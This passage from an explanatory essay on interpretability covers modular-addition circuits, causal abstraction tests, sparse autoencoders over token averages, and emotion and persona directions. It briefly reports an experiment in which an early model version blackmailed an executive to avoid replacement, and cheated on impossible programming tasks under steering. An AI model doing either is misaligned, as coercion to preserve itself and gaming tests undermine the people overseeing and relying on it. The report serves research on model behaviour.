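It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This is largest, at 1, when c equals a + b modulo p.

To add 3 and 5 modulo 7 at frequency 1, we place 3 at (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 at (−0.22, −0.97). The first identity gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62, and the second gives (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78. The point (0.62, 0.78) is the position of 1, the right answer. The scores at all three possible frequencies are:

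| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Total | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but the margin shrinks as p grows. When p is 113, the best wrong answer at any single frequency scores only 0.0015 less than the right one. The best wrong answers differ from one frequency to another, so adding the scores from several frequencies widens the margin. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

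### Ten directions across 512 neurons

For a fixed answer c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the last step needs only a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). Nanda and colleagues therefore examined the weights from the 512 ReLU neurons in the middle layer to the 113 answers. These weights depend almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The part of the weights outside these directions had less than 0.55% of the size of the whole.

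The layer's activations along these directions were close to multiples of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which accounted for 93–98% of the variance. Interventions confirmed that the network uses these directions. When the researchers kept only the part of the layer's activation along the ten directions, the network's loss fell by half. When they removed only that part, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 it would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

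For 433 of the 512 neurons, a combination of sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance. Part of each combination may depend on a + b, but other parts depend on a or b in other ways, and these have to cancel when the next step adds the neurons together.

The network also shows how a gradual change can look sudden. It soon memorised its training examples, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low until around the 10,000th pass through the training data and then jumped, a pattern called grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do with only the five key frequencies and found that the mechanism had been forming for thousands of passes before the jump. The jump came when training removed the memorised solution.

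### Three accounts of the middle layer

In their 2023 study, Nanda and colleagues ran the network on every input and found that products described the result well. Neither a neuron's weighted sum nor its ReLU multiplies two inputs together, and they did not explain how the layer produced these products. For this one layer, their explanation was close to a table of cases, which is the memorised end of the range of features that Chan describes.

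Chan, a co-author of the study, later suspected that the layer used a difference of two squares:

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

With x = −0.90 and y = −0.22, this gives 0.3136 − 0.1156 = 0.198, the first product in the example above. Several ReLU neurons that switch on at different thresholds can approximate the squaring function with straight line segments, so the proposal was plausible.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a different mechanism in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They studied a network closely related to the 2023 one, but it adds modulo 59 and its attention always gives the two numbers equal weight. Zhong and colleagues had found that such networks learn a somewhat different algorithm, which they called "pizza", in contrast to the 2023 network's "clock". The new account therefore supplies the missing explanation for pizza networks, but it may not hold unchanged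 for the original network.

In a pizza network, the middle layer receives the average of the two numbers' points on the circle. The average lies along the line at angle s = w(a + b)/2, at a distance of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, the average is (−0.56, −0.27), at an angle of 205.7 degrees and a distance of 0.62. The layer has to double this angle. Twice 205.7 degrees is 411.4 degrees, or 51.4 degrees after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 1.

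### Neurons as sample points of an integral

Each neuron has a main frequency and a phase φ, which determines the direction on the circle to which it responds most strongly. Leaving aside the distance from the centre, which scales all the neurons of one frequency equally, its output is ReLU(cos(s + φ)). Yip and colleagues noticed that the weight from a neuron to answer c follows cos(wc + 2φ), with twice the phase. If the phases are spread around the circle, the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

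∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs, and we can derive it in three steps:

1. Write θ for s + φ and δ for w(a + b − c). The integrand becomes ReLU(cos θ) cos(2θ − δ). The integral covers a full circle, so it doesn't matter where we start.
2. Expand cos(2θ − δ) into cos 2θ cos δ + sin 2θ sin δ. The sine part contributes nothing, because ReLU(cos θ) is the same for θ and −θ while sin 2θ changes sign.
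3. This leaves cos δ times the integral of ReLU(cos θ) cos 2θ. The ReLU is zero except between −90 and 90 degrees, where cos θ cos 2θ = ½(cos θ + cos 3θ). Integrating gives ½(2 − ⅔) = ⅔.

In calculus, we approximate the area under a curve with a row of rectangles. Here each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase determines where we measure the curve, its output and the cosine in its weight give the height, and the overall size of its weights gives the width.

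A handful of neurons can already do this well. Suppose a network that adds modulo 7 has five neurons at frequency 1, with evenly spaced phases. For 3 + 5, they contribute to the score of answer 1 as follows:

| Phase | Output | Weight for answer 1 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 72° | 0.13 | −0.96 | −0.13 |
| 144° | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 216° | 0.47 | −0.55 | −0.26 |
| 288° | 0 | −0.04 | 0 |

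The contributions add up to 0.53. Multiplying this by the width of each rectangle, 2π/5, gives 0.67, which agrees with the exact ⅔ to two decimal places. The scores for answers 0 and 2 are 0.43 and 0.40, while the exact integral gives 0.42 for both. The errors are never large enough to change which answer scores highest, so these five neurons get all 49 sums right.

None of the five outputs is the cosine of the sum, and two of them are zero, but the result depends on the group. Without the neuron at 144 degrees, answer 5 would score highest for 3 + 5. In the real network, each frequency has roughly a hundred neurons, so each neuron supplies a much smaller part of the total.

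The neurons' phases also help distinguish this account from the difference of squares. To square a few quantities, a layer would need groups of neurons that respond to the same direction but have different thresholds. Yip and colleagues instead found phases all around the circle, and output phases almost exactly twice the input phases.

### How well the integral fits

For each of their network's four main frequencies, Yip and colleagues ran all the inputs to measure the error between the neurons' sum and the exact integral, then calculated an upper limit on that error from the weights alone. They expressed both as fractions of the integral's average size, so a limit of 1 or more would be useless.

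| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Guaranteed limit | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so within each rectangle the curve can differ from the measured height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these largest possible differences, plus an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double, gives the limit, which holds for every input. This calculation needs one pass through the neurons instead of a separate check of each input, but it can't be done from a table of the layer's outputs alone. Yip and colleagues treat the saving as a measure of understanding.

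The limits are still at least about ten times the actual errors. Their calculation uses the worst slope everywhere and leaves out any cancellation between an excess in one rectangle and a shortfall in the next. Yip and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the network approximates so well.

The integral also accounts for only part of the scores. It predicts that they shrink as the distance |cos(w(a − b)/2)| shrinks, so the right answer should stand out least when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. But a formula without this factor explained more of the variance in the scores (98%) than one with it (86%). Most neurons also respond weakly to a second wave, at twice their main frequency. This adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)), which strengthens the right answer when the main term is weak.

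Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks in total, with different random seeds, to check that the first was not a fluke. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and in another 27, fewer than ten neurons broke this pattern. Among the 100, the actual errors were below 0.1 for 82% of the main frequencies. The integral therefore describes most of these networks, but not all. Networks with other designs can differ more. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that simple networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, far more than transformers did, and that changing the training settings led to different circuits.

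### Where the sum is an aggregate and where it is a direction

Before the middle layer, no direction gives cos(w(a + b)). The activation contains the coordinates of a and b, or their average, and the cosine of the sum is a nonlinear function of these, much as temperature is a nonlinear function of velocities. The middle layer's ReLU neurons make the cosine a linear function of their outputs, a weighted sum over many neurons. It is therefore an aggregate, but it is also a direction, because the network's next set of weights computes this sum for the network to use.

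The ten readings also do well on the tests for a macroscopic variable. Many different sets of 512 outputs give the same ten readings, and the last step depends almost entirely on those readings. An experimenter could therefore change the neurons' outputs in any way that preserves the readings, with almost no effect on the last step. Unlike the molecules of a pure gas, however, the neurons are not interchangeable. Each neuron's weights match its phase, so swapping the outputs of two neurons with different phases would usually change the sum.

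The number of features depends on the definition. There are ten directions, but the cosine and sine at each frequency are the coordinates of a point on a circle. We could rotate the axes of that circle and adjust the later weights without changing what the network does, so the network determines the plane but not the two directions within it. If features are the variables of the network's algorithm, there is arguably only one, the sum modulo 113, which the network represents on five circles.

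The description of this variable has also changed less than the explanations of how the network computes it. Researchers have explained the step that produces the angle of the sum as multiplication, a difference of squares and an integral, but in all three accounts the next step uses that angle. Researchers can therefore be right about a feature while being wrong about how the network computes it.

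### Testing a variable by swapping its values

Saying that a network has a variable for the sum means that it carries out an algorithm with such a variable. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides a formal test for this. It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, in which each variable is a function of others and an experimenter can override any variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if there is a map from the network's states to the algorithm's states that respects interventions. This means that changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same state as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running that.

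One example is hierarchical equality, a task where the input is two pairs of objects and the answer is yes if both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm uses one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the second, then compares them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a hand-built network that uses two neurons for each pair. For the first pair, these are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero if the objects are the same, and one is positive if the objects differ. The map from neurons to variables translates "both zero" as "match".

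The test is an interchange intervention, which replaces an internal value with the one it would have on another input. In the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is no. In the input (0, 1, 1, 1), the first pair differs. If we copy the values of the first two neurons from the run on the second input into the run on the first, the algorithm treats both pairs as different, so the answer should become yes. If the network's answer matches the algorithm's for all such swaps, the two neurons play the role of the variable.

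In trained networks, a variable rarely has its own neurons. Researchers therefore transform a layer's activation into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates between inputs, and transform the result back. Distributed alignment search usually looks for a rotation that makes the swaps work, and scores it by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. For addition modulo 7, we could copy the coordinates for the sum from a run on 2 + 2 into a run on 3 + 5. The answer should change from 1 to 4, even though the rest of the activation still comes from 3 + 5.

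*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree exactly under matching interventions without that agreement showing where in the network each variable is. To locate the variables, the map has to give each one a separate block of the network's coordinates. Even then, much depends on which changes of coordinates we allow.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

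Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, the test is almost empty. Any algorithm that solves a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it, as long as the following conditions hold:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Each layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
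- Some activation of each layer leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit in the right order.

Intuitively, an activation that still identifies the input contains, in some form, everything an algorithm could compute from that input. A sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, compute any variable the algorithm needs and expose it as a coordinate. After that coordinate is swapped, the reverse map can choose an activation that the later layers happen to turn into the required answer. A successful swap then shows little about the network, because the map itself carries out the algorithm.

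Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps in practice. They used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, for whether the two names appear in the same order the second time. With a nonlinear map, they reached 100% accuracy on swaps in Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes a network that solves the task.

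With linear maps, the variables in the hierarchical equality task seemed easy to find in early layers and hard to find in the third. With nonlinear maps, they seemed to be present in every layer. So where a network appears to keep a variable can depend on which maps researchers try. But for an algorithm that copies the first object before computing the answer, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was not powerful enough.

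With a strict limit on the maps, researchers may miss variables that a network uses, but with a loose one they may find variables that it does not use. The same problem arose in research on probes, and Sutter and colleagues note that it was never settled there.

### Restricting the maps

The usual answer is to allow only linear maps, because a later layer can easily use information that a linear map can extract. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while a large nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not turn it into a formal argument for linearity. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model.

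Linear maps can also miss variables that a network represents. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks indicate a symbol's position by the order of magnitude of its vector. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps also produce false positives by connecting causally unrelated features to imitate a variable, and that more flexible maps make this more likely. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a further restriction, requiring linear maps that never lengthen a vector, so that they can't amplify a weak signal into a strong one.

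Geiger, Harding and Icard reply differently. They accept that under an unrestricted definition a network implements a great many algorithms, since each map does offer a way to control the network. But they deny that each of these algorithms explains the network. We usually want an explanation to predict what the network does with new inputs as well as account for behaviour already observed, and a contrived map is unlikely to do that. They cite Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to find a model's variables and could then predict whether the model would correctly answer variants of a task, such as a question about a price with the currency changed.

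One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. The map's accuracy was low when the test prompts used different names from the training prompts. Testing maps on new inputs is therefore a good way to expose some of the empty ones. It doesn't remove the choice entirely, because researchers still have to decide which inputs count as new cases of the same task. Joshi and colleagues would have researchers state which interventions they tried and which explanations those interventions can't distinguish, so that readers can see how far a claim extends.

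The dilemma applies less to the modular-addition network than to most networks. Nanda and colleagues took the ten directions from the network's output weights, and only then checked what the neurons' activations along them represented, rather than training a map until its swaps matched their algorithm. The map is linear because the network's next step is linear, and it cannot perform computation that the network itself does not. In a larger model, a direction may be used several layers later or by many components, and researchers usually have to search for the map instead of finding it in the weights.

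## Traits of a whole response as averages over many words

In the modular-addition network, the weights after the middle layer show which sum over neurons the network uses. Traits of a whole response, such as its topic, tone, emotion or persona, are harder to locate. A researcher can average a language model's activations over every token of a reply, and the average may predict whether the reply is sarcastic. But the model writes one token at a time and may never compute that average itself.

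Suppose we measure activations along a direction for sarcasm at each token of two four-token replies. The values are 1, 1, 1 and 1 in the first reply and 4, 0, 0 and 0 in the second, so both average 1. But the model represents sarcasm at every token of the first reply and at only the first token of the second, so a later step that reads only the last token would treat the two replies differently.

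### Why ordinary dictionaries favour local features

An ordinary SAE reconstructs each token's activation separately. This activation can contain information about the whole text so far, which attention heads bring in from earlier tokens. But it must also represent the current word and help predict the next one, and the SAE's loss does not reward separating these kinds of information.

Suppose the activation at each token is a + 3w, where a is the sarcasm direction and w is a direction for the current word. All these directions are perpendicular and have length 1. If the SAE can use only one latent per input, representing the word leaves a squared error of 1 and representing sarcasm leaves 9, so the SAE learns words. Averaging the activations over 100 different words keeps sarcasm at strength 1 but reduces each word's strength to 0.03. Representing sarcasm then leaves an error of 0.09, while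 representing a word leaves about 1.09, so an SAE trained on averages learns sarcasm.

Averaging also makes weak traits easier to detect. If sarcasm adds only 0.2 to each token's reading, and other influences vary independently between tokens with a standard deviation of 1, a single reading is weak evidence of sarcasm. In an average over 100 tokens, the standard deviation from those other influences falls to 0.1, while sarcasm still adds 0.2.

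In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) suggest that SAEs probably find shallow features because the method treats tokens as independent samples, even though neighbouring tokens usually share a topic. They think it less likely that language models have no deeper features. *Priors in Time* (2025) makes a similar criticism and argues that researchers should choose their methods based on the behaviour they want to explain.

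### A dictionary of turn averages

In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, a project of Anthropic's fellows programme, trained an SAE on averages. A turn is one message from the user or the assistant. For a turn of T tokens with activations x₁ to x_T, the SAE's input is

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) / T

The average has as many numbers as a single activation (3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), so ordinary SAE code works on it without changes. The data were assistant turns from a large collection of chatbot conversations. The SAE's dictionary had 32,768 latents, with about 128 active per turn. A second SAE of the same size, trained at the word level, had about 128 active per token.

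In one conversation, a chatbot had to give the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. It answered 95, but the correct answer is 88. The turn-averaged latents active on this reply included one for "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and another for confidently stating false mathematical facts. The word-level latents covered digits and numerical reasoning, but none indicated an error.

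The first description may be inaccurate. The texts that activate this latent most include wrong answers to almost the same puzzle, so it may detect the puzzle and not the mistake. Testing the latent on the correct answer would help show which it detects. The second latent is better evidence, because it also responds strongly to a different kind of error, the claim that 119 is the largest prime number below 100.

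The dictionary also worked on documents about 150 times as long as its average training example. In a 30,000-token research paper on rendering grass, it had an active latent for computer graphics, while the word-level dictionary had no such latent among its top 128. Der and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so they also compared the dictionaries on 2,000 turns.

In the coverage test, a language model summarised each turn under 24 headings, such as topic, tone and certainty. A language-model judge then chose which of two lists of latents described the summary more completely. In the discrimination test, the judge received one list and tried to identify which of ten turns it came from. The table gives the results for the two dictionaries and for a nested one designed to do both jobs. The word-level list ranks latents by their highest activation in the turn, and the nested list ranks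 them by their total activation.

| | Turn-averaged | Word-level | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in rebuilding turn averages | 0.097 | 0.355 | 0.116 |
| Error in rebuilding single tokens | 1.799 | 0.162 | 0.167 |
| Coverage comparisons won | 87.9% | 67.0% | 31.5% |
| Turns correctly identified | 73.9% | 95.0% | 70.6% |

The coverage figures are averages over several opponents. In direct comparisons with the word-level list, the turn-averaged list won 79.7% of the time. It lost on discrimination because rare words and phrases are the easiest way to recognise a text, and averaging mostly removes them. The errors are fractions of the activations' average squared length, so an SAE that always output zero would have an error of 1. The turn-averaged SAE's error on single tokens is above 1.

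The advantage in coverage depends partly on the judge. When Der and colleagues supplied the beginning of the judge's answer, a common way to control its format, turn-averaged latents lost their advantage, winning 49.1% of comparisons. In three other set-ups, these latents won between 63% and 83%. A measure without a judge, based on how similar the latents' descriptions were to the summaries, also favoured them, but only by 0.663 to 0.617.

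The nested SAE uses one dictionary for both tasks. Half of its latents must rebuild the turn average, and all of them together must rebuild each token. It reconstructs nearly as well as both specialist SAEs but does much worse on coverage.

Word-level dictionaries can also contain latents for broad traits. Der and colleagues prompted Qwen to show traits such as evil and sycophancy, then looked for latents that were much more active in these answers than in answers given under the opposite instruction. For evil answers, both the word-level and turn-averaged dictionaries had latents for harmful personas. For sycophantic answers, the turn-averaged latents included flattery and workplace praise, while the word-level latents included encouraging phrases, but also exclamation marks and the phrase "Keep up the good work". Information about these traits is therefore present at some individual tokens,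 and averaging makes it easier to separate from other information.

### Latents that stay stable between neighbouring words

Temporal SAEs keep the single token as their input and change the reward instead. Bhalla and colleagues reserved 20% of the latents for high-level features and trained them to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens. Similarity alone would not be enough, because latents that never changed would satisfy it perfectly. The loss therefore also compares each token with tokens from other texts. Its main term is

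−log [exp(s(z, z′)) / Σⱼ exp(s(z, z′ⱼ))]

where z lists the high-level activations at one token, z′ lists them at the previous token, and s is cosine similarity. The sum runs over the previous tokens of all the texts in the batch, including z′ itself. With two texts, a similarity of 0.9 within the text and 0.1 with the other gives a loss of 0.37. Latents that never changed would have a similarity of 1 in both cases and a loss of 0.69.

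On Gemma 2 2B, the high-level latents changed less between neighbouring tokens than the latents of an ordinary SAE (a score of 0.10 against 0.13), while the remaining latents changed more (0.15). The whole dictionary explained 75% of the variance, against 76% for the ordinary SAE. It was also better for identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, and it lost little information about parts of speech.

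A trained temporal SAE still processes one token's activation at a time, so if its latent for biology stays active through a paragraph, the model's activation at each token must contain something that the latent detects. This is better evidence that the model carries a topic from token to token than an average over the turn, which one very active token could dominate. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated passages, some latents stayed active after the subject changed, which they interpret as the model retaining earlier context.

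The researchers decide how long a feature should persist. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with one chosen at random from up to about 25 positions earlier, accuracy at identifying the question rose by 11 percentage points and accuracy at identifying parts of speech fell by 10. The method may also miss traits that appear intermittently. Der and colleagues note that latents for concepts often fire at scattered positions instead of varying smoothly. An average over a turn can include such a trait, but the temporal loss discourages intermittent firing.

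Steering with the high-level latents changed the content of the model's text and reduced its coherence less than steering with other SAEs' latents did. This shows that their directions can influence the output. But steering usually changes the activations at every token, so it does not show whether the model needs the trait at every token.

### Emotions that follow the passage

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) also built directions from averages in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. The researchers averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, then over all the stories for an emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. Each resulting direction was usually most active at the parts of a story that expressed or implied its emotion.

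These directions mostly track the emotion relevant to the current passage and the next few words. The direction for calm was inactive on a frantic user's message but active on the assistant's measured reply. When a text mentioned two people with different emotions and later referred back to one of them, the direction for that person's emotion became active again. The model also used different directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's, regardless of which one was the assistant.

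Some emotional information carries over from earlier text to later tokens. Sofroniew and colleagues compared two prompts that described a marriage as going well or badly, followed by the same sentence about an anniversary party. In late layers, the reading for "happy" differed slightly between the prompts throughout the shared sentence, and the gap widened at the colon just before the assistant's reply. Emotion readings at this colon also partly predict the average over the reply. In a test with eight other prompts, they had a correlation of 0.87 with the average over the reply's first 20 tokens, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

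Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a lasting emotional state that the model represents at every token, even when the emotion is hidden or irrelevant. They trained a probe to distinguish 15 emotions in five kinds of dialogue. Its accuracy was 71–83% on four kinds and 39% on the fifth, compared with 7% for guessing. But its readings on ordinary documents were very low, and the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The researchers conclude that if such a state exists, the model probably represents it nonlinearly or stores it in a form that attention can retrieve when needed. With retrieval, the model could keep a character's mood consistent without representing it at every token.

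Interventions showed that the emotion directions affect behaviour. In one test, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 learned that a company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction, at 5% of the activations' typical length, raised this to 72%, while adding "calm" reduced it to zero. Stronger steering towards desperation also made the model cheat more often on impossible programming tasks, sometimes with no sign of desperation in its text, so the direction affects more than tone.

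In another experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers steered it only at the tokens naming some of those activities. Steering toward "blissful" raised the steered activities' preference scores by 212 points on average, and steering toward "hostile" lowered them by 303. The scores use the Elo scale, as in chess, and ranged from below 600 to above 2,400 before steering. An emotion can therefore affect a later decision without being present at every token.

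### Persona over a conversation

Persona seems more likely to persist than emotion, because an assistant is supposed to stay the same character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a bard, and averaged the activations over each response. They then subtracted the average for the role-playing responses from the average for ordinary assistant responses. The difference is a direction, the Assistant Axis, that measures how close a model is to its usual persona.

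Over conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to that persona when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variance in the next response's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous response's position. Lu and colleagues infer that the position depends mostly on the latest message and not on the model's earlier position.

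However, a persistent state could produce the same figures. Messages in a conversation about grief resemble one another, so each would help predict a position that the model had kept from earlier in the conversation. Researchers could separate the two explanations by inserting a coding question into a conversation that had already drifted. If the position depends on the latest message, it should return to normal at once.

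Another experiment found that the position in one turn correlated at 0.39–0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the next. But the instruction to play a role was still in the conversation, so two turns could have similar averages either because the model preserved a persona or because it worked out the role again from the text.

Lu and colleagues also stabilised the persona with a method they call activation capping. If h is an activation and v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, the method replaces h with

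h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Capping raises any reading below the threshold τ to τ and leaves other readings unchanged. When applied at every token and in several layers, it reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that imposed a dangerous persona, with no overall loss on tests of other abilities.

Capping acts on each token's reading rather than on the average. With a threshold of 3, it would leave readings of 4, 4, 4 and 4 unchanged but turn 1, 1, 7 and 7 into 3, 3, 7 and 7, even though both sets start with an average of 4. The method's success is evidence that readings at individual tokens matter, but not that the model uses their average.

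### Equal averages and unequal effects

Intervening on an average over tokens is ambiguous in the same way as intervening on total cholesterol, because there are many ways to produce the same value and they may have different effects. Researchers could test for this by producing the same average in two ways, changing the value at one token a lot or at every token a little. If the outputs differ, the average is the researcher's summary and not a variable of the model.

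We can tell without an experiment that the average over a finished response can't have caused the words in that response. A push at the last token can't change the tokens before it, whereas an equal push at the first token can affect all the rest. At most, the model could use a running average of the tokens so far, or use the full average in a later turn.

A language model could easily compute such an average, because an attention head that gives equal weight to every token in a turn outputs a linear transformation of their average. But many heads attend to some tokens much more than others, such as the heads that count characters from the last line break. A strong push can also change how much attention a token receives.

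Very uneven pushes can fail the test merely because the model rescales its activations. Suppose that 100 activations have length 10 and we push either all of them by 1 or just one of them by 100, along a perpendicular direction. The average push is 1 in both cases. But if the model then rescales each activation to length 1, the average reading along that direction is 0.0995 in the first case and 0.00995 in the second, so even a head that averages perfectly would receive averages that differ tenfold. Pushing half the tokens by 2 would be a fairer test, because the average reading after rescaling is 0.098, close to the 0.0995 from the even push.

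The closest large comparison is *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), which started steering at the last token of the prompt and varied the strength of the steering and the number of tokens steered. Across four models and five tasks, steering one token often kept much of the effect of steering the whole response and did less harm to the model's other abilities. It could even control the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. The model can attend to the altered token later, and the text it has already written also influences what follows.

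These results suggest that a trait can persist without constant steering. Brief and continuous steering also harmed other abilities to different degrees, which suggests that they are not interchangeable. But Zhu and Zhu did not match the average steering strength across conditions. The responses also differed in wording, which would itself have changed the activations.

*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studied where Llama 3.2 3B places the correct option when it writes multiple-choice questions. Adding a direction at the second-to-last token of the prompt moved the answer from A to B more effectively than adding it at the last token. Adding the same amount at either token changes the prompt's average activation equally, so the average does not determine the effect. The difference was smaller when the direction came from a trained classifier. Answer position is also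 a narrower property than tone or persona, which may depend less on individual tokens.

Averaging activations over tokens can be a convenient way to find a direction that is also present at single tokens. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built directions such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly from activations averaged over short prompts, and got similar results from the last token alone. They also changed the model's later judgement of a word such as "piano" by steering only that word's tokens.

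None of these studies compared the effects of different distributions across a turn's tokens while holding the average fixed. Researchers could do this by taking a finished turn and shifting its activations at a single layer, by 2 for half the tokens in one condition and by 1 for all of them in the other. They would then compare many sampled replies to the next message. Because the turn's text is fixed, shifting one token's activations can't change another's at that layer, so the average there would be exactly the same in both conditions.

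Der and colleagues already compute most of what an approximate version would need. They estimate how much a small push at each token, along a latent's direction, would change another latent in a later layer, and then average these estimates over the turn. They checked the results by pushing every token equally, so their check can't reveal differences between tokens. Tsao and colleagues' rule for linear aggregates implies that small pushes with the same average have the same effect only if every token's estimate is equal. Reporting how much the estimates vary within a turn would therefore be an easy first test that needs no new interventions.

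## Chess engines and knowledge with no dedicated representation

Some of what a system knows may not correspond to any quantity inside it. Lewis Smith illustrates this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. If AlphaZero prefers move A to move B, and A is much stronger, then in some sense it knows that A is better. But there may be no part of the program that represents why A is better.

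AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these outputs to choose which continuations to explore, then averages the estimates for the positions it reaches. Suppose that a much smaller search explores four continuations after each move, and the network estimates these chances of winning:

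| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Move B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The program plays A because 0.6 is higher than 0.4. Suppose also that the opponent gets a strong attack on the king in lines 2, 3 and 4 after B. A commentator would say B exposes the king, which is true and explains the choice. But this is a pattern across three lines, and the search never checks what the lines have in common. It stores the estimates, the averages and the choice of A. Smith points out that a variable for the choice represents the decision and not the reasons for it. If the program chose A after a search 200 moves deep, the reasons might exist only at the level of the whole system.

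### Explicit, implicit and tacit representation

Smith took the argument from "Styles of Mental Representation", a 1982 essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, explains the three styles that Dennett distinguished:

- An explicit representation is a physical object in the system, such as a stored sentence or picture, that has a content and that the system can interpret and use.
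- An implicit representation is something that the explicit ones logically imply. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears.
- A tacit representation is whatever gives the system a certain skill or disposition, although the system never consults it.

Dennett's example of the third style is a pocket calculator. It explicitly represents the question, the answer and some interim results, but it represents the rules of arithmetic only tacitly, through circuits that engineers designed to conform to them. It therefore answers 2 + 2 without looking up a rule that 2 + 2 = 4.

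Damage reveals the difference between a lookup table and an adding circuit. A table for adding two eight-digit binary numbers has 65,536 entries, and changing one entry changes one answer. An adding circuit has a small unit for each digit, which passes a carry to the next unit. If the unit for the rightmost digit stopped passing on its carry, 16,384 answers would be wrong, a quarter of the total. The table stores each sum in its own entry, where an experimenter can edit it, but no part of the circuit stores an individual sum.

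The network that adds modulo 113 also has tacit knowledge. Its activations explicitly represent the two numbers and the angle of their sum, but not the trigonometric rule that connects them. The network follows that rule because of its weights. We can be fairly confident about this because researchers have reconstructed most of the algorithm.

Tacit knowledge differs from knowledge spread over many units. The angle of the sum is spread over hundreds of neurons, but it is explicit because the next step reads it. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, warns against equating explicit representation with any one form of storage, or with what a system is aware of. The human visual system processes much information that never becomes conscious, yet the brain probably represents it explicitly.

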